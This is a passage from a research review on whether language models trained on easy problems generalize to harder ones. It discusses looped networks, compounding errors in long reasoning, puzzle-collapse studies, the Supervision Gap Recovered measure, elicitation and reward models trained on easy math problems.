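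Results were similar for mazes. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones, with difficulty rated by how human players did, and extra iterations helped there too. Hard chess puzzles resemble hard exam questions more than longer strings do, because they have the same 64 squares as easy puzzles.

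When these networks ran for many more iterations than in training, their answers eventually got worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. If a network is trained only on its answer after 30 iterations, it isn't trained to keep that answer on the 31st. Small errors can also build up until the network no longer retains the original problem.

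Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They gave the block a copy of the problem at every iteration, so that the network can't lose it, and they trained the network from partly finished solutions. In each round of training, the network first runs for a random number of iterations, say 12. Training then treats the result as a new starting point and adjusts the weights so that a further random number of iterations, say 7, leads to the correct answer. Because the starting point keeps changing, the network can't learn a special behavior for a particular iteration, such as the fifth. It has to learn a step that improves the solution from its current state, even if that state contains errors.

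With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings could solve prefix sums of 512 bits, and networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 201 × 201 mazes. The last bit of a prefix sum is the parity of the whole string, so these networks extrapolated on the same task that transformers fail. However, they were convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only neighboring positions. That design suits a procedure that moves along a string or spreads through a maze one step at a time.

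Transformers with repeated layers, known as looped transformers, have had more mixed results. When McLeish and colleagues trained transformers with general positional encodings on sums of up to 40 digits, a single layer repeated 16 times did better on longer sums than 16 separate layers, with about a tenth of the parameters. Repetition also helped produce the 99.1% result with Abacus embeddings. In sorting, looped networks were better at finding the smallest number in a longer list (68.5% against 49.7%) but worse at sorting the whole list (2.6% against 4.5%). These comparisons kept the total depth the same, so the benefit came from reusing the weights and not from extra iterations on harder problems. Reusing weights probably also explains ALBERT's benefit on chains of assignments.

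### Looped language models

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter language model built around a repeated block and trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose, sometimes dramatically, as it ran for more iterations, up to the computation equivalent of a 50-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the architecture works at scale and that a language model can use repeated computation without generating intermediate text.

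Benchmark scores that rise with more iterations are not yet evidence that extra iterations let a language model solve harder problems than those it trained on. A model trained with many iterations will probably do badly if it stops after a few, so its scores would rise as it approached the number used in training, even if further iterations added nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks, by contrast, improved on larger mazes when they ran for more iterations than in training. The benchmark questions, unlike the larger mazes, are also not known to be harder than the training data.

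Later work has made looped models more efficient to train and more flexible. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) takes layers from an ordinary pretrained model, repeats a block of them and continues training. This is much more efficient than starting from random weights, and it improves performance on reasoning tasks. Like the late removal of positional encodings, it changes the architecture after pretraining and then lets the model adapt. The model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) is meant to choose its own number of loops for each token, using more on harder inputs. This would save computation, but a model could learn to do it without generalizing to problems unlike those in its training data.

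Whether such models can run far beyond their training depth depends on how their internal state changes as they keep looping, which is where the small networks first failed. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers expect looped models to improve with more computation but have not thoroughly analyzed these changes.

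A direct test would fine-tune a looped language model with a fixed number of loops on short problems, such as sums of up to 10 digits, and then vary the number of loops on sums of 10, 15 and 20 digits. If the small-network result holds for language models, accuracy on 20-digit sums should keep rising past the number of loops used in training, while accuracy on 10-digit sums should already have leveled off. If both level off at the training number, looping has made the model more accurate in general but has not helped it generalize to longer sums.

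## Extrapolation when models write out their steps

Many of the proven limits on transformers apply only when the model answers in a single pass. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can in principle simulate any computation, because any program consists of small steps that each read and change a little of the computer's memory.

GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks when its reasoning was turned on. But a model does not always learn a solution that it could express in steps. LaMDA models fine-tuned to write scratchpads still failed to compute parity on longer strings. Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

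### How errors add up

Errors compound over written steps as they do over the digits of a long sum. If mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it gets a 100-step solution right about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step solution about 37% of the time.

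Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the number of steps H that a model can complete with a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

H, the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test but makes H ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests with short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

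Under these assumptions, the length of the training examples makes no difference. If a small network's accuracy collapses just beyond its training length, its accuracy on the individual steps must have dropped.

Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If a model makes one error per 1,000 steps but corrects nine in ten of its errors, one per 10,000 steps remains, and its success rate on 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A model does worse if its accuracy per step falls as the solution gets longer.

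### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

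Without written reasoning, even the best of seven open models, Qwen3-32B, kept a correct total for 15 turns less than half the time. That corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, although the model was almost perfect on the first turn. The first turn is easier because adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. But accuracy kept falling on later turns, even when the researchers gave credit for adding the right number to a wrong total.

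To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, which they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Length barely affected models with over 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

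Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of a perfect run, because a run with an earlier mistake is already imperfect. It matters when a model could still recover from a mistake, or when partly correct work has some value.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the successful ones. This may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. Another possible reason is that the prompt leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

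### How many steps fit in one answer

The researchers also gave models a list of words all at once and found the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about 1 trillion) managed at most six words. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and about one per 540 for Gemini.

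These results from 2025 show that models can carry out a simple procedure for a long time. They don't show that the models generalized beyond their training lengths, because the experiment does not establish how long the calculations in the training data were. A model could also, in theory, add different parts of the list in parallel, so the figures may not apply to tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

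In the turn-by-turn test, larger models kept a correct total for longer, whereas size had no consistent effect on how far small addition networks extrapolated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may have redundant circuits whose errors cancel out, but combining several answers from a model did not produce the same improvement as making the model larger.

### Puzzles that grow until models fail

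Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, report a much sharper failure. They gave language models four kinds of puzzle and made the puzzles larger until the models could no longer solve them. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

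Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

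Part of the collapse may come from the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve about 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. This would look like a collapse on a chart by number of disks, even though the accuracy per move never changes. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models initially followed the correct plan for many moves, which suggests that they found the plan but failed to carry it out. However, independent errors would not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

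*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a short reply that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It identifies a clear mistake in River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues still scored the models as failing, so those scores are not evidence about the models. The objection doesn't affect the smaller versions of River Crossing or the other three puzzles.

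Lawsen also argues that long answers can exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens, which Lawsen acknowledges is well below the limit. Lawsen suggests that models instead cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain some of the failures, but one example isn't enough to tell how many.

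When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, several models almost always succeeded, though there were few trials. The models had evidently learned the procedure. But the same short, well-known program works for any number of disks, so writing it doesn't test whether a model can carry out a longer calculation. A model that can run code wouldn't need to work out the moves itself, but many reasoning problems are hard to turn into a program.

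The number of moves is also a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move. Blocks World involves rearranging stacked blocks, and the prompt asked for the fewest possible moves. The shortest solution is much harder to find than just any solution, although the grading accepted any valid one. A model can therefore make over 100 correct moves in one puzzle and fail at another with a much shorter solution.

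### New maps and longer routes

Researchers can't tell how far these puzzles go beyond a commercial model's training data. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) controls this by training eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps. The networks first learned the layout of every map from 10 million random walks, a small-scale substitute for pretraining. These walks were much longer than the routes in the next stage, so the networks had already trained on long sequences. They then trained on shortest routes of up to 20 steps, on only one map. The only steps they wrote were the directions in the route, such as "east, east, south", with no reasoning beforehand.

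The networks found over 90% of routes no longer than those in training, on maps where they had never trained on shortest routes. They did much worse on longer routes, even on the map they had trained on. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and asked the networks for each part separately.

| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
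|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, among routes with both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The bottom row falls steeply, which suggests that long routes are hard not only because they contain more difficult stretches. If that were the only reason, a network that can solve both parts of a route should almost always solve the whole. Tong and colleagues conclude that the network becomes unstable when it has to apply its method many times in a row.

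Splitting the route also makes the problem easier by giving the network a point on the shortest route that it would otherwise have to find. Tong and colleagues found that the network's internal signals contain information about the remaining distance to the goal, which the network may use to choose each move. They tested this only for distances of up to 20 steps. If the network has no reliable estimate for longer distances, it could go wrong at the start of a long route, before any errors have built up.

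Adding a few longer examples to the training data removed most of the failure. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, accuracy on 30-step routes rose to almost 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and routes of 80 steps made accuracy worse. Henry and colleagues' bound also implies that a few long examples can help as much as many short ones. But this remedy requires correct answers to problems at least as long as the target, and someone who can label only easy problems doesn't have those answers.

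One of the findings about training data also held for a pretrained model. With the same number of training examples, the small networks scored 94% on new maps when they learned one route for each of many pairs of points, and 82% when they learned 32 routes for each of fewer pairs. Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 worked solutions to physics problems. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 77% with one solution to each of many varied problems, but only to 70% with ten solutions to each of fewer problems. The test problems came from the same category as the training problems, so this experiment does not test generalization to harder ones.

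### Training on smaller planning problems

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on harder problems than those in the fine-tuning data. Each problem lists the steps of an everyday task, how long they take and which must come before others, and the model has to find the shortest total time. If a salad takes 30 minutes to prepare, its dressing takes 10 and serving takes 5, the answer is 35 minutes, because two people can prepare the salad and the dressing at the same time. The researchers represented each problem as a graph, with steps as points and ordering constraints as arrows, and measured its complexity by counting the points and arrows.

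They trained Qwen models on 802 problems of complexity 14 or lower. In plain supervised fine-tuning, the model learned only from questions and final answers. In distillation, it learned to imitate correct written solutions from a larger model. In STaR, it learned from its own written solutions that reached the right answer. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for those with a correct answer in the required format.

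Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder problems, and GRPO did best. Plain fine-tuning was the only method that did not train the model to write its reasoning, so the model had to learn to compare all the possible sequences of steps in a single pass. Distillation and STaR are also forms of supervised fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence against imitation in general. The result also doesn't measure how close the models came to the performance they would have reached by training on the harder problems.

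Models had more trouble with a change of format than with an increase in complexity. Lin and colleagues wrote the same kinds of problems in ordinary language, as graphs or as code, and training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help with the ordinary-language versions. For example, one model trained only on graphs added up all the times in a plan for a fishing trip. It got 85 minutes instead of 80 because it did not account for one person being able to buy the bait while another bought the fishing pole.

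Training on graphs and then on descriptions worked better. With GRPO in both stages, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 78.2% of the descriptions right, compared with 69.8% after the same number of training steps on descriptions alone. When distillation replaced GRPO in the second stage, accuracy was only 46.2%. Tong and colleagues' networks transferred easily from one map to another, but all their maps used the same format, and the networks had already learned every layout from the random walks.

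### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

The training methods rank differently for the small networks than for the Qwen models. Tong and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that rewarded the network for each correct shortest route, starting from networks already partly trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning never beat the best network trained only by imitation, on new maps or on longer routes. Its advantage was that repeated passes through the same data did not make the network worse on long routes, as they eventually did with imitation.

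Reinforcement learning did not seem to teach the networks better solutions that appeared only with repeated sampling, either. When Tong and colleagues sampled ten routes for each question and kept the shortest, networks trained by either method improved. But the best of ten routes from networks trained by reinforcement learning only matched a single route from networks trained by imitation. The two methods also led to almost the same mix of errors on long routes. About half of the wrong routes never reached the goal, and most of the others reached it by a detour.

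The rankings may differ because of what the models had to imitate. The small networks copied complete, perfect routes that a program had calculated, which left little to discover through trial and error. Tong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most when good solutions are hard to produce but easy to check. The Qwen models imitated written reasoning that reached the right answer but did not necessarily use the best method, or the one easiest for a small model to follow. They also had abilities from pretraining that rewards could strengthen, and GRPO used much more computation than the imitation methods did.

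Someone who relied on the small networks to choose a training method for Qwen would have chosen imitation and got worse results on the harder problems. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because the task and the imitation data also differed.

In both studies, a program could check every answer that earned a reward. When people can check answers only to easy problems, researchers can train a reward model on those problems and use it to score attempts at harder ones. The reward model must then also generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

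## Studies of easy training data on natural benchmarks

On exam questions and word problems, pretrained models often do nearly as well on hard problems after training on easy ones as after training on hard ones. In several of these studies, though, the models got most of the hard problems wrong whatever they had trained on.

### Measuring what easy data is worth

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on the same hard test questions: one with no examples of the task, one with easy examples and one with hard examples. Their measure, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), is

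SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. If the model gets 40% right with no examples, 48% with easy ones and 50% with hard ones, the SGR is (48 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 80%. Easy examples gave eight of the ten points that hard examples gave, but the model still gets about half the questions wrong.

The questions came from four benchmarks. ARC has school science questions, and the part of MMLU that Hase and colleagues used has high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k has grade-school math word problems. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways: grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how low a probability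 smaller language models assigned to the correct answer. These measures correlated only weakly with one another.

They trained the models in three ways. In the first, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on 160 examples to pick the right answer from the model's internal vectors. In the third, they used QLoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, also on 160 examples. The table gives the main results for prompting Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

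| Benchmark | Measure of difficulty | Easy | Hard | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3 to 5 | 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Thinking required | Levels 1 to 2 | Levels 4 to 5 | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU | Education level | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 | 72% | ±93 points |
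| GSM8k | Steps in solution | 2 to 3 | 6 to 11 | 79% | ±60 points |

The estimates all lie between 70% and 100%, but only the ARC results are at all precise. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but they tested only whether the SGR differs from zero, and for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The intervals are wide partly because there was little improvement to recover. Across all MMLU questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. That gap is only 8.5 points, so an error of one point in the easy-trained model's accuracy shifts the SGR by about 12 points.

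The pattern was fairly consistent across models and methods. On MMLU, the SGR was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With QLoRA, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on every benchmark except GSM8k.

Llama-2-70B also did worse on GSM8k than on any other benchmark. It solved fewer than 30% of the problems with six or more steps, whatever the difficulty of the examples in the prompt. A high SGR is also easier to get on GSM8k because the model does so badly without examples. It solved only 4.8% of all GSM8k problems with a general instruction to think step by step, and 56.2% with eight worked examples. If a model solves 5% of the hard problems without examples, 23% with easy examples and 28% with hard examples, its SGR is 78%, even though it solves over a fifth more problems with hard examples than with easy ones.

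Easy data also became less useful as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, the SGR for prompts was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. The high-school and college questions come from MMLU and the 3rd- and 8th-grade questions from ARC, so the drop from high school to 8th grade may partly reflect a change in the style of question. The drop from 8th to 3rd grade is within ARC. It could be chance, given how uncertain the MMLU estimates are, though Hase and colleagues found some decline with the other training methods too. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, the losses from a wider gap were significant.

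Easy examples can be a better use of a labeling budget even if hard examples are somewhat better for training. Hase and colleagues compared training sets of equal cost, assuming that a hard example costs twice as much to label, and easy data gave better results more often than not. Easy data also gave better results on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

### Drawing out what the model already knows

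Hase and colleagues explain their results by elicitation, meaning that the examples get the model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining rather than teach it new skills. They suggest that the examples may lead the model to answer according to an internal representation of whether a statement is true. If the same representation covers 3rd-grade and college science, the difficulty of the examples should matter little.

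The examples may only show the model the format, such as answering with one of four options. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in the same format with trivial questions, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, and tried them on two models with MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples, and in three of the four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. Format can't be the whole explanation, although it could account for part of the gain. In the same test, hard StrategyQA examples without written reasoning gave Llama-2-70B no improvement, so there is no gap to recover and the SGR is meaningless in that case.

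Later work supports elicitation in other ways. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with each other as judgments about a single concept. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels scored about as well on average as one trained with them, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. To do this, the model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

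If training elicits abilities a model already has, it should also work less well on a model with fewer of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on as few as eight problems and found that the results depended on pretraining. Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in mathematics, responded differently from Llama models. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama responded much as Qwen did.

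### When something else is easier to draw out

If easy examples work by drawing out something the model already represents, they might draw out the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard benchmarks hide this risk, because truth is the most prominent difference between the answers in most of them.

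To test the risk, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8k problems, one correct and one incorrect. They made a randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out, for example by adding exclamation marks or having a character in the prompt agree with it. Their easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. In other tests, the method had to separate true from false political claims when the claims also differed in political leaning, or to give low confidence to questions with no objective answer.

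None of the easy-to-hard or unsupervised methods did reliably well on these tests. Most methods learned the most prominent feature even when the prompt specified a different one, so they detected political leaning more readily than factual accuracy. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped only partly.

The easy and hard data here differ in more than difficulty. A probe trained on statements like "51 is larger than 48" has to generalize to whole solutions of word problems, which is a bigger change than from high-school to college physics. The results are therefore weak evidence against the SGR figures. They do show that even when a model has the knowledge, the training can elicit something else. Someone who can't label the hard questions might not notice this.

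### Easy chess puzzles

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The strong model has to avoid learning the mistakes. An appendix covers training only on easy examples with correct labels, where the model instead has to apply what it learned to a different kind of problem. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which situation is more relevant to supervising future systems. People's labels could well combine the two, since people tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones.

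One experiment fine-tuned OpenAI models on chess puzzles, each with an Elo rating based on how human players did on it. The models learned to give the first move of the solution from up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. On the whole test set, they did better than the same models without fine-tuning, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, they did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

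The gains extended some way past the training range, often to puzzles rated 1,500 or more. But on the hardest puzzles, training on easy data brought about zero improvement, so the SGR would also be about zero, provided that training on hard puzzles helps. One difference from Hase and colleagues' experiments is the amount of training. A few examples, or even 160, can't change a model much, while 50,000 easy puzzles can make it specialize in easy puzzles. Burns and colleagues describe such a shift, in which the models came to do well on easy puzzles and underperformed on hard ones. Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3, which failed on larger multiplications, had also trained on many examples, about 1.8 million.

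The appendix also reports results on language tasks. It defines a question's difficulty by how large a model has to be to answer it correctly and consistently. With the number of training examples fixed, accuracy on the full test set generally rose as the training questions got harder, though large models trained on easy questions often did well. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty instead, models trained on the easiest 30% generalized very well. That ranking may have been unreliable, since GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra text made them easier for a small model.

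### Judging hard solutions after training on easy ones

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this difference to get more out of easy training data. They split MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels, into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Their models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics. The test set had 500 problems, slightly more than half of them hard.

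They start from earlier findings that models trained to write solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones, but their own results only partly agree. The table shows how many hard problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved after fine-tuning on two collections of written solutions.

| Training problems | Solutions from PRM800K | Solutions from MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |
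| Levels 1 to 3 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 13.0% | 15.3% |

Training on easy problems was almost as good as training on hard ones, and slightly better than training on both. The test had about 260 hard problems, so even the largest difference in the table is only about eight problems. The models therefore did about equally poorly on hard problems after either easy or hard training. Hase and colleagues would count this as a success because they report how much of the gap easy data closes.

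Sun and colleagues then trained reward models, which score solutions. They trained their process reward model on solutions to easy problems with a label on each step. This reward model estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a low probability for any one step makes the score low. To answer a hard problem, the language model writes many solutions. The method then adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

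In one example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the problem asks for the hallway's length. The robot moves at 400 meters an hour, so the answer is 10 meters. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 and 99 gave 10. At least one of the solutions that gave 36 mixed up hours and seconds. A majority vote would pick 36, but the weighted vote picked 10 because the scores of the solutions that gave 10 added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for those that gave 36.

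With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test using labels only for easy problems. The best result from simple voting by a model trained on easy problems was 46.0%, with 256 solutions per problem. The larger number of solutions may explain some of the difference. Weighted voting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that judging solutions generalizes from easy to hard problems better than writing them does.

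That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Simple voting already solves many of the easy problems, which leaves less room for improvement on them. All the reward models tested were trained on easy problems, so the tests show that such models are useful on hard problems but not how close they come to reward models trained on hard ones. For many level-5 problems, none of the generated solutions reached the right answer, so no vote could choose it.

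The method also worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama and a reward model on introductory problems, then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. For the 34-billion-parameter version, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 6.0% with a single program to 10.7% with this selection. For competition problems, it rose from 1% to 3%, a difference of two problems out of 100.

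### Rewarding easy problems only

Sun and colleagues also used a reward model to train the language model. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on easy solutions from PRM800K and continued training it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Further training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, rewarded for correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
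| Hard problems, rewarded for correct answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| All problems, rewarded for correct answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| All problems, with the easy-trained reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Training on hard problems lowered accuracy on hard problems, probably because the model rarely solved them and so received few rewards to learn from. Rewards from the reward model trained on easy problems worked better than rewards based on the correct answers to all the problems, perhaps because the reward model could reward good steps in a solution that reached a wrong answer.

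Most of the benefit was on easy problems, however. The best reinforcement learning run started from the MetaMath solutions and reached 34.0% on the full test, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Compared with fine-tuning alone, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, a gain of about three problems. Another reinforcement learning method reached the same scores without using any hard problems. The voting experiments are therefore clearer evidence than the training experiments that the reward model can judge solutions to hard problems.

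Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, and several newer studies vary the difficulty of the problems. In Lin and colleagues' planning experiment, reinforcement learning on simple problems helped with more complex ones. They describe this as consistent with Sun and colleagues' results.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found that such gains level off. They wrote 40 programs that generate math problems of adjustable complexity and trained Qwen models on the simpler problems. For example, a model might train on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then be tested on a 12-sided figure. Reinforcement learning notably improved performance on problems of medium complexity but was much less effective on the most complex. It helped little when a problem combined two skills that the model had learned separately, and hardly at all when the problem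 needed a different approach. Each problem comes from a known rule, as in small-network research, so the results show that a pretrained model can also stop improving some way past its training range.

Whether easy or hard problems are better for training depends partly on which benchmark score is used to compare them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on easy or hard problems. In one pair of runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five math benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 35.7% with easy problems and to 34.0% with hard ones. On OlympiadBench, a difficult benchmark, easy training raised accuracy from 30.7% to 35.1% and hard training left it unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter model, easy problems gave a slightly higher average, but hard ones gave slightly higher accuracy on OlympiadBench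 and the 2024 AIME competition. The difference on AIME was one problem out of 30.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also measured pass@128, the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered this share. Training on hard problems barely improved single-attempt accuracy on them, but it steadily increased the number of problems that the model could sometimes solve and the original model never had. The model also gradually forgot how to solve some easier problems.

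If training on easy problems mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, it may be enough to raise single-attempt accuracy, as it was in most of these comparisons. Hard problems seem to add something that easy ones do not when the aim is to solve problems the model could not solve before, and people are least likely to have labels for those problems.

### What this says about small-network predictions

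Because the SGR is relative, high values are compatible with failures such as GPT-3's on multiplication, as Hase and colleagues note. But this doesn't fully reconcile the two bodies of work. LaMDA, fine-tuned on parity with 10 to 20 ones in each string, was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. If training on strings with more ones would make it perfect on those strings too, the SGR is (50 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0, so easy data fails on parity even by the relative measure.

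Elicitation can explain the difference. Pretraining text contains a lot of science and mathematics but does little to teach a model to compute the parity of long strings, so training on easy parity examples has no existing ability to elicit, just as in a network trained from scratch. If this explanation is right, results from small networks should hold better for skills that pretraining doesn't teach than for knowledge that it does.

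If the findings from small networks hold, models should fail on problems with more steps than those in training. Only some of the benchmark studies test this, because harder questions don't always take more steps. College physics questions, for example, may require more knowledge than high-school ones but not a longer calculation. Where harder problems take more steps, as in GSM8k, StrategyQA and many of the *OMEGA* problems, easy data helped, but the estimates are uncertain or the gains ran out. These results are roughly in the direction the small networks would suggest, but milder than their sudden failures.

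Including a small share of longer routes in the training data removed most of the failure in Tong and colleagues' route-finding networks. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, however, replacing easy examples with hard ones usually made little difference. Their models had probably trained on many long solutions during pretraining, whereas the small networks had not trained on any long shortest routes until these were included.

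These studies, though, leave most of the theory untested. Nobody has written C-RASP programs for trivia or physics questions, or calculated the questions' sensitivity or globality, so the theories make no predictions about them. The questions also don't require unusually long inputs. Hase and colleagues allowed 300 tokens for a GSM8k solution, far fewer than Llama 2 can handle, so the experiments can't show what happens at unfamiliar positions or which positional encoding is best. None of the studies trained the same model from random weights, and such a model would answer science questions poorly after 160 examples.

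Researchers could make both kinds of measurement on the same model using the retrieval and copying tasks of Veitsman and colleagues. They could fine-tune GPT-2 on either short or long strings, test both versions on long strings and calculate the SGR for each task. They could then repeat the comparison with short and long examples in the prompt of a larger model. C-RASP predicts that fine-tuning on short strings will do worse than fine-tuning on long ones on the four tasks without C-RASP programs. The elicitation account predicts that short and long examples will work about equally well on any task the model learned in pretraining, whether or not the task has a program.

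## What counts as harder in each literature

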